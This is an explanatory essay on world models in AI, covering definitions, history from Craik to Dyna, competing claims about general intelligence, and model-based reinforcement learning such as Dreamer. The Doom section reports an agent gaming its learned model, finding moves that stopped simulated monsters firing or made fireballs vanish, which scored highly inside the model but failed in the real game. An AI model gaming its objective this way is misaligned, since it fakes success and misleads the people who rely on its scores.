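# World Models as a Route to General Intelligence: The Claim and the Missing Definition

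## What a model of the world is and where the idea came from

In artificial intelligence, "world model" is an umbrella term for a system's internal representation of its environment, which it can use to predict what will happen. Many researchers hold that a machine has to learn such a model before it can be generally intelligent, which roughly means competent across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) lists the prominent researchers Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio among those who think world models are essential.

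Researchers do not agree on what a world model is. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". The term has been applied to predictors of how a system changes, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. Zhu adds that even a rule for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing a world model. By that definition, nearly every competent agent already has one, so the claim that general intelligence needs a world model is close to trivial. The claim is substantive only under the narrower definitions, where it concerns how to build intelligent machines and could be wrong.

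### A robot in a corridor

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to act by trial and error from rewards. In a simple example, a robot stands in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charger in cell 5. It has two *actions*, left and right. Its wheels slip, so a move takes it one cell in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and leaves it where it is with probability 0.2. A move into an end wall also leaves it in place.

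The *state* is a description of the environment at one moment that is sufficient to predict what can follow. Here the cell number is enough, because how the robot got to cell 3 doesn't affect what happens next. If the battery could run flat on the way, the state would also have to include the charge. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state $s'$ from the current state $s$ and an action $a$, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$. For a move to the right from cell 3, $P(4 \mid 3, \text{right}) = 0.8$ and $P(3 \mid 3, \text{right}) = 0.2$. Five cells and two actions make ten such cases, which together fully describe how the corridor works. A robot that has learned these probabilities, or an approximation to them, has a *transition model*, which is its estimate of the transition function and may be wrong.

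An *observation* is what the robot receives from the environment, and it may reveal only part of the state. If the only sensor detects walls to the left and right, the robot can recognise cells 1 and 5, but cells 2, 3 and 4 all give the same reading. A robot that has just left cell 1 must be in cell 2. If it then tries to go right twice more and senses no wall, it is in cell 4 with probability 0.64, cell 3 with probability 0.32 and cell 2 with probability 0.04. The robot doesn't have enough information to improve on this estimate, and it can make the estimate only if it remembers what it has done and sensed.

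A *reward* is a number that scores what happened, say 1 for reaching the charger and 0 for anything else. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action. "Always go right" is a policy, and in this corridor it is the best one. In the general setting Zhu describes, a policy takes the task and the whole history of observations and actions, and gives a probability for each possible action. The aim of learning is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

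*Planning* means using a transition model to compare actions before taking any of them. From cell 3, with two moves left, the robot has four possible sequences. Right-right reaches the charger with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the other three never reach it. To calculate this, the robot predicts the state after the first move, then feeds that prediction back into the model to predict the state after the second. A chain of predictions like this is a *rollout*, and small errors grow along it. If the model's slip rate is 10% instead of the true 20%, the robot will calculate about a 66% chance of getting from cell 1 to cell 5 in four moves, when the true chance is about 41%.

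A robot that uses an explicit transition model to choose its actions is *model-based*. A *model-free* robot learns a policy without one. It might keep a score for each action in each cell, raise the score when the action leads to reward or to a cell with good scores, and pick the action with the highest score. After enough runs it goes right in every cell, and an observer could not tell it from the model-based robot. If the charger is then moved to cell 1 and both robots are told, the model-based robot repeats its calculation with the same ten transition cases and turns round. The model-free robot's scores are still highest for going right, so it has to relearn them by trial and error. However, it spends no time on calculation and cannot be misled by a bad model.

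If the robot had a camera, each observation would consist of many thousands of pixel values. A neural network could turn these into a much shorter list of internal numbers, called its *latent representation* of the image. That list may well encode the cell number, but it might encode the lighting instead.

### From Craik's bridge to learned models

The idea that people reason with models is older than computing. *What are mental models?*, a page on the psychology of reasoning, traces it to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1896 described reasoning as a series of experiments on a mental diagram. AI researchers usually cite the version by the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that thought has three steps: translating outside events into symbols, deriving further symbols from those, and translating the result back into a prediction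 or an action. For example, an engineer can design a bridge mentally and conclude that it will bear a train without having to build it and send a train over it.

Craik used "model" to mean a physical system that has a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, though it need not look like that process. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers that adds up oscillations of different frequencies to reproduce the rise and fall of the tide at a given place. An organism that carried "a 'small-scale model' of external reality and of its own possible actions" could try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arose.

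Craik offered this as a hypothesis and called the physiological evidence for it scanty. He also expected any such model to break down somewhere, because a model is only an analogy. More important for the later argument, his proposal requires both that something in the head share the structure of the world and that the organism use it to choose among actions. The tide predictor meets only the first condition, because it has no actions to choose among.

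Early AI researchers wrote their models by hand. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a planning program for robots and used "world model" to mean a set of logical statements about one situation, such as where the robot and the boxes are. An operator like "go from a to b" turned one world model into another by deleting some statements and adding others. In the terms of the corridor example, their "world model" is a state, and the operators serve as the transition model. This technical meaning differs from any now in common use.

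Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU is the better-known case. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes a system that answered questions and obeyed commands in ordinary English, using general information about the world as well as grammar to decide what a sentence meant. Its world was a table top with coloured blocks and a robot arm, all simulated by the computer, according to the teaching page *SHRDLU the Robot*. The program could handle questions about that world, such as whether a pyramid can support a block. But according to Quanta Magazine, hand-built models of this kind could not handle the complexity of more realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on internal models altogether.

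The alternative was for the system to learn its model from experience. Several groups built systems that did this around 1990, and two of their designs show the range of what "world model" has since meant in reinforcement learning.

Richard Sutton's Dyna, described in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990), gives an agent a policy, an estimate of how good each state is, and a world model meant to mimic "the one-step input-output behavior of the real world". This is a learned transition model that also predicts the reward. The agent alternates between real steps, which also update the model, and imagined steps, for which the model supplies the next state and the reward. It learns from both in the same way.

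The first time a trial-and-error robot reaches the charger in the corridor, it learns only that going right is good in cell 4. A Dyna robot can then use its recorded transitions to work out, without moving, that going right is also good in cells 3, 2 and 1. Sutton tested Dyna in a maze of 6 by 9 cells, with 0, 10 or 100 imagined steps for every real one, and averaged the results over 100 runs. All three versions improved, but the two with imagined steps improved much faster. With 100 imagined steps, the agent was generally following the shortest path by its fourth trip from start to goal.

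He also changed the maze partway through. When he blocked the short path and opened a longer one, one version of Dyna earned almost no reward afterward, while two others found the detour after about 800 time steps. When he opened a shortcut and left the old path clear, only the version with a built-in bonus for actions it had not tried recently found the shortcut. A learned model goes out of date when the environment changes, and an agent that still gets good results from it has little incentive to test it. Sutton acknowledged that these problems were small. The states were few enough to list in a table, and the agent could always identify its current state.

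Jürgen Schmidhuber, then in Munich, dropped that last assumption. *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* (Schmidhuber, 1990) deals with agents whose current input is not enough to determine the best action, like the corridor robot that can sense only walls. He used two recurrent networks, which have a kind of memory because they carry information forward from one time step to the next. One network, the controller, acts. The other learns to predict the controller's next inputs, including "pain" and "pleasure" signals that serve as rewards. Because the predicting network is differentiable, the system can calculate how a small change to the controller would have changed the predicted pain, and adjust the controller to reduce it.

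The results were modest. In one experiment the controller had to balance a pole on a cart without information about how fast either was moving. Before learning, it failed after about 25 time steps on average. Within a few hundred trials some attempts lasted more than 1,000 steps, but the system never balanced the pole indefinitely. The best of these results came from a "perfect model", for which the experimenters supplied the equations of the cart and pole instead of having a network learn them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a good model helps a controller than that a network of 1990 could learn such a model.

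A year later Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, defined the world model as a module that learns to predict future inputs from previous inputs and actions. Sutton's world model in Dyna predicts the next *state*, whereas Schmidhuber's predicts the next *observation*, so any knowledge of the underlying state has to form inside the network as a by-product. Schmidhuber also pointed out that earlier systems had no measure of how reliable their predictions were, so a controller could rely on a wrong prediction as much as on a right one.

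Credit for the idea is still disputed. Schmidhuber's retrospective *Deep Learning* (2020) dates recurrent networks as general-purpose world models to his own work of 1990, and describes the systems that began appearing in 1987 as less powerful ones for fully observable environments. *The Eighty-Year Argument*, a 2026 blog post by DeSegur, quotes LeCun's reply: "I did not 'invent' world models, and neither did Juergen." LeCun instead credited the optimal control theorists of the late 1950s and early 1960s. The phrase was in use by 1990, when *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun, Möller and Linden) applied it to a network trained on interaction with an unknown environment. Schmidhuber remarked in 1991 that people "often" called such predictors adaptive world models.

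The term "world model" became a catchphrase much later, with the 2018 paper "World Models" by David Ha and Schmidhuber. In that paper, an agent learned to play simple video games with the help of a network that predicted compressed versions of what the agent would see next.

### One phrase in three fields

By then cognitive scientists had been using the idea in their own way for decades. In the current version, as Mitchell (2023) describes it in *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, people have abstracted models of the physical and social worlds, and of themselves, which reflect the causes of events and not just correlations among them. People use these models to predict, to plan in unfamiliar situations and to imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently. A transition model includes much less. Dyna's table of the maze could be used to look up the result of going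 left from a given position, but it didn't represent why a wall stops movement, and it would be useless in a different maze. Mitchell also notes that how brains implement such models is much debated, so the human case does not show how to build one.

The reinforcement learning architecture Dyna clearly has a world model, because the programmer put in a component with that name and trained it to predict. The open questions are how accurate the predictions are and whether they help the agent act.

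The third use came from the study of language models. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its developers train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting its parameters so that the tokens that actually came next become more probable. They then usually refine it with further examples and reinforcement learning. Nobody supplies a state or a transition function during the basic training. Yet these models could do things nobody had explicitly trained them to do, such as play the board game Othello. Quanta Magazine reports that prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, concluded that something like Craik's small-scale model must have formed inside them. In this use, a world model is something researchers look for in a network by examining its internal activity, and the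 main question is whether it exists at all.

Suppose someone trains a language model on written logs of the corridor robot. A researcher of the third kind would look inside the network for numbers that track which cell the robot is in. A reinforcement learning researcher would want the probabilities of the next cell for any action, and a cognitive scientist might ask where the robot would be now if it had turned back two moves ago. A network can pass the first test and fail the others. If the logs contained only moves to the right, it could track the robot's cell accurately but be unable to predict the result of a move to the left.

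## Five versions of the claim and who holds them

Both "needs" and "world model" are ambiguous in the sentence "General intelligence needs a world model", and researchers use it to make at least five different claims. In the table, "world model" means something that predicts the next state or observation after an action, though some of the people who make these claims use the term differently.

| Version | Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
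|---|---|---|---|
| A | A world model helps an agent learn faster or plan better. | The same agent does better with a learned model than without one, given equal experience and computing time. | The model brings no gain, or its errors cancel the gain. |
| B | Any sufficiently general agent encodes one, however its developers built it. | A proof, or a method that extracts accurate predictions from every broadly competent agent. | One broadly competent agent that demonstrably encodes nothing of the kind. |
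| C | The agent needs a distinct component that developers train to predict and that the agent plans with. | Agents without the component keep failing at tasks that agents with it can do, even as both grow. | An agent without it becomes just as competent, at similar cost. |
| D | The system must learn its model from sensory data and action, and not mainly from text. | More text stops helping with physical tasks, while video or physical practice still helps. | A system that learned mostly from text copes with unfamiliar physical tasks. |
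| E | A world model is enough, or nearly enough, for general intelligence. | An accurate model plus a simple planner gives competence across unfamiliar tasks. | A system predicts accurately and still fails, for example because it cannot remember or plan far ahead. |

### How the versions come apart

A could be true and B false if a world model saved effort but wasn't necessary. Sutton's maze experiment is a small example, because the agent with no imagined steps also improved, only more slowly. In the simpler case of the model-free corridor robot, "always go right" is the best policy whether the wheels slip 10% or 20% of the time, so the policy carries no information about the slip rate. But neither agent is general, and a defender of B can reply that an agent facing a wide enough range of tasks would have to encode what these two leave out.

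Suppose developers train one very large network to act, give it no component for prediction, and it becomes competent at everything they try. Along the way it comes to encode how the world responds to its actions, spread across parameters that also do other work. B is then true. C is false if it means that no general agent could exist without the separate component, a strict reading that would imply B. But most people who defend C seem to mean that building the component in is the practical way to get a general agent. That claim compares costs, and it could survive if the network had been extremely expensive to train.

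The corridor robot also gives an example of C without D, if its written logs contain moves in both directions and the cell number before and after each move. A developer could estimate all ten transition cases by counting lines of text, then give the result to a planner. The robot would then plan with a separate predictive component learned from text alone. This is easy because the logs record the state explicitly. Defenders of D doubt that text can describe, say, the way a wet cloth folds as explicitly.

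D can also hold without C, if a single network learns from video and action and a world model forms inside it. Someone can therefore accept a later version of the claim while rejecting an earlier one.

E requires much more than D. A robot with a perfect transition model of the corridor, learned through its camera and its own moves, still needs a goal and a way to plan before it can do anything useful. Planning may be the harder part. Even with two actions, there are more than a million possible sequences of twenty moves. In Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, an IBM article from early 2025, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell says researchers have understood since the 1960s that simple, uniform world models make planning intractable. His example is someone who plans a vacation by working out the exact sequence of 800 million muscle activations in advance.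 People avoid this by using many models at many levels of abstraction, from "take a trip" down to moving a finger.

So whether E is true depends partly on what "world model" covers. If the term includes the hierarchy, the memory and the planner, E becomes easier to defend but is a much weaker claim.

### Where the proponents stand

Almost nobody disputes A. Russell told Brodsky that "AI has been using world models since the 1950s", and that proposing them now is about as novel as suggesting that mathematics could be useful for physics. Learned predictors like Sutton's came decades after the 1950s, so Russell's remark must cover hand-written models too. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* gives a learned example, DreamerV3, an agent that improves its behaviour by using its model to imagine future scenarios. Russell's remark is a fair answer to anyone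 who presents A as a discovery, but it doesn't settle whether the model has to be a separate component or what it has to learn from.

The main disagreement is over C. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks that ordinary language-model training already produces a world model. In an essay excerpted in oook.info's *'world model' in AI*, Melanie Mitchell quotes him as saying that a network that learns to predict the next word "is learning a world model", because text is "a projection of the world". He means an internal world representation, a compressed and usable summary of people and their circumstances. If such a representation is good enough for general intelligence, C and D are both false. If it only tracks the situation, as a network might track the robot's cell without being able to predict the result of a move to the left, both could still be true.

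According to Quanta Magazine, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are making a related bet that a world model will form inside a network without anyone designing it, given enough video, 3D simulation and other data beyond text. This is close to version D without version C.

Yann LeCun holds both. In a 2022 position paper quoted by Scientific American, he suggested that the ability to learn "internal models of how the world works" may explain why people can act well in situations they have never met. He means a model that the system uses to predict the results of actions and to plan. Quanta Magazine reports that he expects it to be built on an entirely new architecture. He left Meta in November 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), a Paris company that raised $1.03 billion in seed funding in March 2026, before it had a product. In July 2026 he told a conference in Paris that language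 models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

His colleagues and co-authors sometimes make narrower claims. AMI Labs co-founder Pascale Fung called world models indispensable as AI moves into the real world, according to 雷峰网's July 2026 report on a talk she gave, *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. That could be true even if a machine confined to mathematics and software needed no world model. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-wrote, say only that world models "may help". They find the argument for architectures that predict in a latent representation persuasive, but add that their goal does not dictate a specific architecture, and they reject the idea of one paradigm for everything. Their position is the practical reading of C, stated with some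 caution.

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, argues for C on psychological grounds. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) he argues that intelligence starts with the capacity to model a changing world, infer its state, and choose actions by their likely effects. He says this capacity is one of the "core functions of brains that exist from the start" and does not simply emerge from learning to predict patterns in images, speech or other sensory data. Mice have it, though they have no language and their brains are about a thousand times smaller than ours. He would therefore build the modelling and planning machinery first and add language afterwards, following the order in which children develop.

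Lio Wong and colleagues, whose work he describes, built a version of this. Their language model translates what someone says into a probabilistic program, which is code that represents uncertain facts and how they depend on one another. A separate procedure then runs Bayesian inference on the program, updating its starting assumptions with the new information to work out what is probably true. Because the language model only has to translate, it can be much smaller than one that also has to reason.

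Tenenbaum agrees with LeCun that text is the wrong starting point, but he puts more weight on what the system has before it learns anything. In arguing against relying on scale, he cites how uneven language models are. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, in December 2025, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. The gap is odd, but it doesn't show that a missing world model is the cause, and GPT-5.2 is now a year old. Tenenbaum calls scaling "a bet worth pursuing, at least if you have a trillion dollars". He doubts that it is the best route to human-like intelligence, which is a weaker claim than saying it cannot work.

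Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses "world model" in two senses that are easily confused. She told Scientific American that a language model "already has a very good world model", though nobody quite understands how it works. Here she means general knowledge of how the world works. But she also thinks AGI (artificial general intelligence) is impossible without a system that takes in a continuous stream of input and updates its understanding as it goes. She expects a more clearly defined world model to supply the memory of space and time that language models lack. In this second sense, a world model is a running estimate of the state of the system's surroundings.

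Version D has the widest support among the company founders. LeCun put it most bluntly in early 2025: "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text." One of his reasons is that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through sight as the largest language models take in from text.

Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the image database ImageNet and co-founded World Labs in 2024, argues from evolution. In an interview broadcast on October 21, 2026, which 虎嗅网's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026) gives in Chinese, she says that intelligence began before language, about 500 million years ago, when trilobites first sensed light and began to tell predators from prey. She says AI should next pursue what she calls "spatial intelligence". The history is a reason to think that perception matters, but not that a machine has to acquire its abilities in the order that animals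 did.

*Atlas* (2026), the announcement of the latest model from her company, World Labs, makes a broader claim about what world models do, saying that they "generate, reconstruct, and simulate any possible world". Their uses include rendering imagined scenes for creative users and helping robots plan. These are generative world simulators. The model is a distinct, purpose-trained component, but often its user is a person exploring a scene, and in those cases no agent is planning with it. Atlas also learned from text, among other data. The announcement is more modest about intelligence, presenting this work as the pursuit of spatial intelligence without saying that general intelligence depends on it.

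The chipmaker AMD agreed in September 2026 to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion, according to *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026), and completed the purchase in November. *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Li is now AMD's chief scientist. A price like that reflects what buyers expect from products and staff as well as from the research idea, so it is weak evidence for any of the five versions.

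Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, holds a milder form of D. He stepped down as its chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan (2026), *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). In an interview that Teamday's *Demis Hassabis* summarises, he says that language turned out to be "richer than we thought", but that text does not capture spatial dynamics, intuitive physics or the experience of moving a body. In June 2026 he doubted that models which improve themselves on text and code alone would reach AGI, according to 凤凰网's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026). At the same event he said that "Imagination is a type of simulation", Semafor reports. He has also cited Google's video generator Veo 3 as a sign of progress toward general intelligence because it models intuitive physics so well.

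Hassabis, unlike LeCun, makes the need for separate work on world models conditional. According to Stellar Moments' *demis hassabis day after agi wef panel*, notes on a January 2026 panel at Davos, he thinks world models and continual learning (the ability to go on learning after training) will be critical missing ingredients if AI systems that improve themselves cannot reach general intelligence on their own.

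Yoshua Bengio is harder to place. Quanta Magazine includes him among those who consider world models essential for AI that is "truly smart, scientific and safe", but that phrase fits versions B and C equally well.

None of these people defends E. AMI Labs says it aims to build systems that understand the physical world and also have persistent memory, reason, and plan complex sequences of actions. Hassabis told Big Technology in January 2026 that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs", naming continual learning, better memory and long-term planning as likely ones. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, a forum post that collects his remarks, lists world models as one item among several. Tenenbaum's design also needs goals and a way of weighing rewards against costs. E is mostly what a reader might take away from headlines about the "next frontier" of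 AI, and refuting it does little to undermine the researchers' actual positions.

### What "general intelligence" is supposed to mean

Every version except A also depends on the term "general intelligence", which LeCun rejects. He said in early 2025 that human intelligence is quite specialised, so calling the goal artificial *general* intelligence is "kind of a misnomer". His team at Meta preferred "advanced machine intelligence", the name his company now uses.

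Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking, seeing and planning, and that people mistake this range of abilities for generality because they cannot easily notice what lies outside it. They give chess as an example of something humans are bad at. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but he is good only by human standards, since ordinary computer programs beat him easily.

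Hassabis and Elon Musk objected to an earlier form of this argument in December 2025. They said it confused general intelligence with *universal* intelligence, which means acting well in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. They argued that human brains are general because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

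Both sides have a point, and they are partly talking about different things. Hassabis describes what a brain could learn under ideal conditions, while the paper describes what it can do under real ones, which matter more to an engineer. But most "possible problems" in the paper's sense are arbitrary puzzles that nobody will ever face, so a system could fail at nearly all of them and still be general in a sense people care about.

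The paper then checks whether existing definitions of AGI are feasible, consistent and measurable. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, fails on feasibility because the range covers every computable environment, and no system with finite resources can perform well in all of them. The paper bases this objection on the "no free lunch" theorem that no single learning method is best for every problem. Hassabis's definition, a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can, fails on consistency because it calls the set of tasks humans can do "general". OpenAI's definition, a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, fails on measurability because testing it would take an ever-growing list of benchmarks.

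Hassabis could answer the consistency complaint by dropping the word "general" and keeping the same goal. The authors anticipate this and reply that the wrong word leads the field to copy humans, when machines could be more useful at what humans cannot do.

Their alternative is *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. The measure is how quickly the system learns something new. They expect specialised systems to perform better, and say that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. They leave "useful" undefined and call its exact meaning largely beside the point. But measuring the speed of learning requires choosing which tasks to time, so without that definition the proposal doesn't meet their own demand for a clear metric.

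In these terms, LeCun could accept roughly this version of the claim: the most promising way to build machines that quickly learn new and useful tasks is to give them a learned, action-conditioned world model to plan with. Researchers could test it by giving systems with and without such a model tasks that are new to both, then comparing how much time and practice each needs to learn them.

The choice of goal affects how hard the claim is to prove. The two corridor robots performed differently only after the charger had moved, when the model-based one adapted faster. A definition of intelligence based on speed of adaptation therefore favours world models, while the two robots might score equally under a definition based on tasks a system can already do.

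Hassabis's definition favours them in a different way. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), in October 2026 he shortened his forecast for AGI from 3–5 years to 2–3 and described AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. If imagining the results of an action is one of those abilities, AGI includes it by definition, though the machine would not need a separate component to do it.

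## World models as predictors of what actions do

In reinforcement learning, a world model is essentially a transition model like the corridor robot's. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the narrow definition as a learned transition function $\hat{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ coupled with a reward predictor $\hat{R}(r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$. The hats mark estimates, and $t$ counts time steps. The agent needs the reward predictor because imagined moves earn no real rewards. The term is often used more loosely. *DreamerNav*, a 2025 paper on robot navigation, uses "world model" as a synonym for model-based reinforcement learning.

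The action is the important part of the definition. A transition model has to correctly predict the effects of even those actions the agent doesn't usually take.

### Learning a transition model and using it

Each training record contains a state, an action, the reward and the next state. In the corridor, the robot can learn by counting. If it has tried to go right from cell 3 fifty times and reached cell 4 on 41 of them, it estimates the probability as 0.82. Counting fails for camera images because no two are identical, so a neural network has to learn the probabilities, much as a language model learns those of the next token. Zhu points out that control engineers have long learned such models from data, which they call "system identification". For a simple linear system, this amounts to a least-squares regression on recorded states and actions. With any of these methods, the model is reliable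 only for states and actions like those in its training data.

The agent can then chain the model's predictions into rollouts and plan by adding up the predicted rewards. In *model predictive control*, which Zhu describes, the agent searches for the best sequence of actions over a limited number of steps, carries out only the first action, observes the result, and plans again. The agent can instead train a policy on the rollouts as if they were real experience, as Sutton's Dyna did.

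### How errors build up

Suppose a model predicts the next state correctly 98% of the time. If its errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance that a rollout is right for all 50 steps is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. For 16 steps it is about 72%. For a 90% chance of 50 correct steps, the model would have to be right about 99.8% of the time.

Real errors are rarely independent. One wrong prediction can put the rollout in a situation that never occurs in the training data, where the next prediction is likely to be much less than 98% accurate. But an error can also disappear later in the rollout. If the corridor model misses a slip in cell 2, it will still correctly predict that the robot is in cell 5 after enough moves to the right, because the wall stops the robot there. And an agent that replans after every step replaces each prediction with a new observation, so it can complete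 a 50-step task without a correct 50-step rollout.

A more serious problem is that the agent searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward, and a plan can score well because the model is wrong about it. The harder the agent searches, the more likely it is to find such a plan. Zidan and colleagues still list compounding errors among the field's persistent challenges. The best-known demonstration of an agent exploiting such errors comes from the 2018 paper that popularised the term "world model".

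### Training inside the model's own predictions

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built an agent from three parts. The *encoder* compresses each video frame into a short list of numbers $z$, and learns to do so by trying to reconstruct the frame from the list. The *predictor* is a recurrent network. It takes the current $z$, the action and its own memory $h$, and gives a probability distribution for the next $z$. This distribution can have several separate peaks, so "the monster shoots" and "the monster doesn't shoot" remain distinct possibilities and do not blur into an average. The *controller* turns $z$ and $h$ into an action with a single linear formula:

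$$a_t = W_c\,[z_t \; h_t] + b_c$$

In a car-racing game, the controller had only 867 parameters, compared with about 4.3 million for the encoder and 420,000 for the predictor. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of random play and trained the encoder and predictor on them without rewards. They then improved the controller with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variants and builds on the best. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Ha and Schmidhuber's paper was the first to make training on a model's latent predictions work at scale from pixels, though the basic architecture goes back to Schmidhuber's 1990 work.

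The racing game counts as solved at an average score of 900 over 100 trials. The agent scored 906 ± 21, the first known solution, but only 632 ± 251 when the controller received $z$ without the predictor's memory. The difference suggests that prediction is valuable, although the controller practised in the actual game and the agent only read the predictor's memory, never running the model forward to plan.

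A replication described in a blog post, *world models*, casts further doubt on it. The agent scored 860 ± 120 with a trained predictor and 870 ± 120 with one that kept its random initial weights. The post suggests that a single frame does not show how fast the car is moving, and that even an untrained recurrent network retains some trace of earlier frames. The agent seems to have needed a memory in this game, but training that memory to predict did not measurably improve its score.

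The second experiment is a real test of the model because the controller practised only inside the model's predictions. It uses a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and 750 counts as solved. Here the predictor also learned to predict whether the player would die, so it could replace the game entirely during practice. Ha and Schmidhuber then tested the controller in the actual game.

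The results depended heavily on a setting called *temperature*, which controls how random the sampled predictions are.

| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | not applicable | 210 ± 108 |

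At the lowest temperature, the controller was almost perfect inside the model but slightly worse than random play in the real game. The monsters in the model never fired, whatever the player did, so the controller had nothing to learn. In early experiments it also found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting or made fireballs disappear as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber note that the controller could see the predictor's internal memory, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

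More randomness made these tricks less reliable, and at a temperature of 1.15 the agent beat the best score on the public leaderboard, 820 ± 58. With still more randomness, the game inside the model became too hard to learn from. The scores inside the model don't show that 1.15 is the right setting. If anything they are misleading, since the highest of them goes with the lowest score in the real game. So although the controller trained entirely inside the model, finding the right temperature required tests in the real game.

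### Dreamer

Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed this approach furthest, in a series of agents called Dreamer. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Dreamer trains the encoder and the predictor together as one model, so the latent representation can become easier to predict.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. At each step, a recurrent network updates its memory from the previous memory, latent representation and action:

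$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The model predicts the latent representation of the next image from $h_t$ alone, $\hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$. When the image $x_t$ arrives, the encoder computes the actual representation, $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$. Training makes the two distributions more similar. It also requires $h_t$ and $z_t$ to contain enough information to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. Making the distributions too similar would leave $z_t$ easy to predict but with no information about the image, so training stops bringing them closer once the difference is small enough.

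To imagine, the agent skips the encoder and feeds $\hat{z}_t$ back in place of $z_t$. Each rollout starts from a stored real situation and lasts 16 steps. The policy, a network called the actor, chooses the actions. Another network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from each state, including reward that would arrive after the rollout ends. In the real environment, the actor chooses actions without looking ahead.

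The short rollouts limit compounding error, but the critic has to estimate the value of everything that happens after they end. In the video game Minecraft, where the agent acts 20 times a second, a 16-step rollout lasts 0.8 seconds. An experienced human needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps, to find a diamond. Even a model that predicted each step with 99.99% accuracy would have only about a 9% chance of predicting that many steps without an error. Dreamer practises in imagined fragments of less than a second rather than imagining the whole search, and the critic learns to assign higher values to situations from which a diamond is more likely.

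DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with a single configuration, in eight domains ranging from Atari games to simulated robots. In Minecraft it received a reward for each of 12 milestones, from collecting a log to finding a diamond, and every episode took place in a new random world. All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps without human examples, and none of the algorithms that Hafner and colleagues ran for comparison found any.

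*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same paper, reports that Dreamer found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training. Hafner told Scientific American (2025) that Dreamer needs about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond. The researchers also made blocks break within a few time steps. Normally a player has to hold down a button for hundreds of steps to break one, which an agent that starts by choosing at random among 25 actions would almost never do.

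In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 without access to the game. Its two-billion-parameter model learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The agent first imitated the players and then practised inside the model. Using ordinary mouse and keyboard actions, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 one-hour test episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%. No previous agent had found a diamond after learning only from recordings.

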